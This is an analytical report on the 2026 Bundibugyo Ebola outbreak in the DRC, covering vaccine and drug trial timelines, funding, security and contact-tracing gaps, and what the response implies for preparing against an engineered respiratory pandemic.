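Bundibugyo vaccine results are due in 2027. The first authorisation of a COVID-19 vaccine came 307 days after WHO declared an emergency. To beat that, a regulator would have to authorise a Bundibugyo vaccine by 20 March 2027.

### What went faster than in 2014 and 2020

The early steps were much quicker than in West Africa. WHO declared an international emergency 12 days after the first report, compared with 138 days in 2014, according to *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (Lurie and Kelland, 2026). The same step took 30 days for COVID-19. Lurie runs CEPI's preparedness and response work, and Kelland is its chief scientific writer.

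Within three days of the declaration, CEPI had activated six networks of laboratories, trial specialists, manufacturers and regulators that it had set up in advance. Within two weeks it had funded three vaccines, each built on a different platform. Its largest award, up to $50 million, went to Moderna. The first volunteer received a vaccine 80 days after the first report. This took more than twice as long in the West African epidemic, even though vaccines against the Zaire strain were already in early development.

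Oxford began testing its vaccine in people faster than it had in 2020, but Moderna was slower. Oxford's COVID-19 vaccine reached its first volunteer 114 days after WHO first heard of the disease, and its Bundibugyo vaccine took about five weeks less. Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine took 76 days, while its Bundibugyo vaccine took about 90, reaching its first volunteer in Canada in early August.

Manufacturing was the most impressive part of the response. The Serum Institute made trial doses in 14 days, compared with 16 days in 2025 for a Rift Valley fever vaccine that used the same carrier virus. It also made far more than a trial needs. IPPS reported a stockpile of 620,000 doses, with 4,000 for research use. That would be enough to vaccinate 50 people around each of 12,400 patients, roughly the number the DRC had confirmed by the end of November. The world therefore had a useful supply of a matched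 vaccine for an outbreak of this size months before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked.

Unless the virus entered the population several times, it had probably been spreading unnoticed for longer than CEPI estimates. CEPI puts the time between the first case and the report to WHO at less than two weeks. But Ebola usually takes about two weeks to pass from one person to the next, so a single case in late April could have led to about 900 confirmed cases by 17 June only if each patient infected about five others, when the usual figure is below two.

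### Why no Bundibugyo vaccine was ready

Scientists first identified Bundibugyo virus in Uganda in 2007, in an outbreak with 131 confirmed cases. It appeared again in the DRC in 2012, with 62. So few cases gave companies no reason to develop a product (Infection Control Today, 2026). By 2013, researchers had shown that a vaccine based on a modified livestock virus called VSV protected monkeys from a lethal dose of Bundibugyo. On the hundredth day of the 2026 emergency, CEPI was still arranging to manufacture a VSV vaccine for human trials, and the two vaccines on faster platforms were further along.

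Bundibugyo is a filovirus, one of the viral families that researchers are best prepared for. Developers had designs for the target protein, blood samples from survivors and some early vaccine constructs. But they had no substantial data on this virus from the platforms they wanted to use, and still had no quick way to measure an immune response to it. Most earlier work was on the Zaire and Sudan strains and Marburg virus.

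The delays in moving samples across borders also held up laboratories that already had suitable tests. The Uganda Virus Research Institute fared better because earlier CEPI funding had given it samples, reagents and a laboratory fit to handle them. One of its researchers said that without these the team would have been "just observing".

CEPI now supports five Bundibugyo vaccines and hopes to bring at least two to emergency authorisation. The fifth comes from Minapharm, an Egyptian company that plans to move production to Cairo, according to CEPI's *African Bundibugyo ebolavirus vaccine candidate to be advanced to clinical trials* (2026). CEPI (2026) reports that Moderna has promised poorer countries at least 500,000 doses if regulators license its vaccine.

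### The Zaire vaccine already in the stockpile

One licensed vaccine, Ervebo, might have helped. It protects against the Zaire strain, and Gavi funds a stockpile of it, but whether it protects against Bundibugyo is unknown.

Researchers tested blood from 179 West Africans who had received licensed Ebola vaccines. Three months after a dose of Ervebo, the antibody response to Bundibugyo was about one-eighth as strong as the response to Zaire, according to CIDRAP's *Existing vaccines induce antibody response against the Ebola virus*. Nobody knows what antibody level is enough to protect a person, so the result doesn't show whether Ervebo protects against Bundibugyo.

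In May, WHO's advisers did not prioritise Ervebo for a trial. They changed their minds on 31 July, after new data pointed to possible cross-protection. The stockpile's managers then released 70,000 doses, 20,000 for a trial and 50,000 for health and frontline workers. By 13 September only 2,307 of those workers had received the vaccine, about 20% of the target group at that point, according to Xinhua's *DR Congo Ebola outbreak remains "uncontrolled" as transmission trends diverge* (2026). The efficacy trial began in October.

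It took about five months to start testing Ervebo, which already had a safety record, a manufacturer and a stockpile. The early caution was reasonable in some ways. If Ervebo turns out not to work, people who trusted it may take more risks, and CEPI worries that its use could affect acceptance of the newer vaccines. But laboratories could have measured those antibodies years before the outbreak, for much less than the cost of developing a new vaccine, and doing so would probably have brought the decision forward by weeks.

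The trial, called Tumaini, tests several vaccines under one protocol. It uses ring vaccination, offering vaccines to the contacts of confirmed patients. In early November a WHO expert group recommended adding the Oxford and Moderna vaccines (WHO, *Two new candidate vaccines to join Ebola trial as treatment research advances*, 2026). The Congolese regulator approved Oxford's, and the first participants received it in Bunia on 30 November. Moderna's doses were already in the country and should be given soon, according to Epicentre's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026).

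### Money, conflict and missed contacts

The joint plan of WHO and Africa CDC, the continent's public health agency, called for $518 million. By late August, funders had paid out $333 million, about 64% of that. CEPI said it needed another $128 million to avoid delaying the late-stage trials. Pfizer alone had spent about four times that on manufacturing before regulators authorised its COVID-19 vaccine.

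Money would not have solved the security problem. Armed groups operate in Ituri and North Kivu, the worst-affected provinces, and in early December attackers killed two men transporting supplies for the response. WHO's director-general warned that containment would become "nearly impossible" unless the violence stopped. The two provinces accounted for 94% of the cases reported in the preceding three weeks.

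Health workers were also missing many of the people they needed to find. In October and November they followed up 79% to 84% of known contacts each week, below the target of 95%, according to WHO. *Testing of Ebola vaccine begins in Congo* (ABC News, 2026) reported that new cases kept appearing among people nobody was monitoring. Africa CDC said in October that 60% to 70% of deaths were occurring outside health facilities. On 1 December, 25 of 40 deaths were outside health facilities (Herriman, *Ebola outbreak update as of December 1*, 2026).

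These gaps would limit the effect of any ring vaccination campaign. If health workers reach half of a patient's contacts in time and the vaccine is 90% effective, it prevents only 45% of the infections among all the patient's contacts. Lurie and Kelland acknowledge that surveillance and contact tracing were too weak to support an effective vaccine rollout.

### How the epidemic slowed without a vaccine

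Between 17 June and 30 July, confirmed cases doubled about every 21 days. Between 13 September, when CEPI reported just over 7,200 cases, and 29 November, the doubling time was roughly 100 days. Four of the eight affected provinces have gone more than 42 days without a new case. Too few people had received Ervebo by September to explain much of the slowdown, so it was probably due mostly to isolation, safer burials, contact tracing and changes in people's behaviour.

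The doubling time makes the improvement look bigger than it was. The DRC has confirmed an average of roughly 60 to 80 new cases a day since mid-June, so for most of this time the epidemic has been closer to a plateau than a decline. The doubling time lengthens even when daily cases hold steady, because the total keeps growing. The official count also misses some infections, because violence and mistrust keep health workers out of some areas.

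### The treatment trials

Doctors started testing drugs sooner than vaccines. The PARTNERS trial enrolled its first patient on 2 July, 46 days after WHO declared the emergency. Its organisers had agreed on the core protocol at a workshop in Kampala in February 2024, before anyone knew which filovirus would cause the next outbreak, so they only had to add sections for this virus and these countries.

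PARTNERS tests the monoclonal antibody treatment MBP134 and the antiviral remdesivir. The trial randomises each patient twice, once for each drug, so a quarter receive both drugs, a quarter only MBP134, a quarter only remdesivir, and a quarter supportive care alone. This design is efficient because every patient contributes to the evidence on both drugs. The main measure is the share of patients who die within 28 days.

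The randomised treatment trial enrolled 200 patients in about seven weeks, which IPPS called the fastest recruitment ever for a trial of its kind in Ebola. More than 1,000 had joined by 30 November, according to Channel Africa's *Ebola Bundibugyo treatment, prevention trials could deliver results in three weeks*. At an early count, about 21% of participants had died, compared with about 50% of confirmed patients in the wider outbreak.

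That gap is not evidence that the drugs work, because the early count combined all four groups. Patients also had to reach a treatment centre alive to join the trial, while most of the outbreak's deaths occurred elsewhere. Good supportive care may also explain some of the gap. Still, rumours that researchers were using people as guinea pigs eased once residents saw fewer coffins leaving the trial centres.

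With 1,000 patients, the trial compares about 500 who received each drug with about 500 who did not. At a death rate near 21%, chance could easily produce a difference of up to five percentage points, so the trial might miss a modest benefit. Dexamethasone lowered the COVID-19 death rate by less than three points overall, and showing that took more than 6,000 patients.

A second trial, EBO-PEP, tests whether drugs can protect people after a high-risk contact. Most participants take obeldesivir, an antiviral pill, while small children and pregnant women receive remdesivir through a drip. More than 800 people had joined by the end of November, out of a target of around 1,000.

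Independent monitors plan to review both trials in December and decide whether the findings are clear enough to release before Christmas. A release then would come about seven months after WHO declared the emergency, even though the drugs and protocols were ready before it began.

### Outbreaks where vaccine candidates already existed

Three recent filovirus outbreaks went very differently.

| Outbreak | Were doses ready beforehand? | From declaration to vaccine trial | Confirmed cases |
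|---|---|---|---|
| Sudan virus, Uganda, 2022 | No, although candidates existed | First doses arrived after 79 days, too late for a trial | 142 |
| Marburg, Rwanda, 2024 | Yes | About 10 days | 66 |
| Sudan virus, Uganda, 2025 | Yes, in the country | 4 days | 12 |
| Bundibugyo, DRC, 2026 | No | 199 days for a matched vaccine | 12,668 by 4 December |

In 2022, manufacturers had to produce and ship trial doses while Uganda was bringing the outbreak under control. When the same virus returned in 2025, doses of one candidate were already in the country, and researchers began a trial almost at once. Rwanda could also draw on the PARTNERS protocol, and researchers there were enrolling patients within three weeks.

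The vaccines can't be credited with keeping these outbreaks small. Uganda ended the 2022 outbreak without one, and in 2024 and 2025 too few people caught the disease to show whether the vaccines worked. Rwanda and Uganda also had functioning health services and found most contacts quickly. But the comparison does show how much time suitable doses already in storage can save at the start of an outbreak. It also shows that developers struggle to finish these vaccines because small outbreaks end before a trial can show whether a vaccine works, which leaves it unproven when a large outbreak begins.

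### What carries over to an engineered respiratory pathogen

A well-funded response to a pandemic would probably produce evidence faster than the Bundibugyo response did. A pandemic that reached rich countries would draw far more money, and governments would not leave a vaccine programme $128 million short if their own citizens were dying in large numbers. Most trial sites would be safe from armed attack, and regulators would have more staff. Trials would also collect cases quickly, because millions of people would be exposed and researchers would not have to trace them one by one.

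More money may speed up the early stages of vaccine development less than people expect, though. The COVID-19 response had enormous funding, yet its leading vaccines took about as long to enter efficacy trials as the Bundibugyo vaccine did. The funding helped much more with later stages, by paying for very large trials and early manufacturing.

In other ways, Bundibugyo was the easier case, because it was a known virus and developers could copy the approach used in a licensed vaccine for a close relative. They might have neither advantage against an engineered pathogen.

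Responders also had more time than they would in a respiratory epidemic. Even if respiratory infections doubled only every 14 days, which is slow, 1,000 infections would grow to about 19 million in 199 days. Over most of the Bundibugyo outbreak, each patient has infected about one other person on average, a number known as R. If R were 1.1, a vaccine that was 90% effective could stop the spread by reaching about 10% of people at random, or fewer if health workers gave it to the right contacts. If R were 3, the vaccine would have to reach 74% of people at random.

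Ring vaccination depends on how Ebola spreads. People with the disease are generally not infectious until they have symptoms, and they mostly infect relatives, carers and mourners, whom health workers can list. A respiratory virus that spreads before symptoms would pass to strangers on buses and in shops. Health services would then need to vaccinate whole populations, which would take far more than 620,000 doses. The outbreak tested laboratories, trials and fieldwork, but it barely tested mass manufacturing.

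The DRC's difficulties could recur in a deliberate epidemic. An attack might take place during a war, and a respiratory virus that began in a rich country would soon reach places with weak clinics and little trust in the authorities. The Bundibugyo response is a fairly realistic guide to the problems of delivering vaccines and treatments in those places.

CEPI's Lurie and Kelland describe the speed of the response as unprecedented, but concede that it did not change the course of the epidemic and that "even faster than ever is often not fast enough". They still consider the 100 Days Mission within reach. They were appealing for money at the time, which gave them a reason to stress both the progress and the shortfall.

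The dates support their claim about speed, at least compared with 2014. The evidence that 100 days is achievable is weaker, because it took almost twice that long just to begin testing whether a matched vaccine works. The goal looks more realistic for a virus whose vaccine has already been tested in people and has doses in storage, as was the case in Uganda in 2025. Even there, researchers started testing quickly but did not learn whether the vaccine worked.
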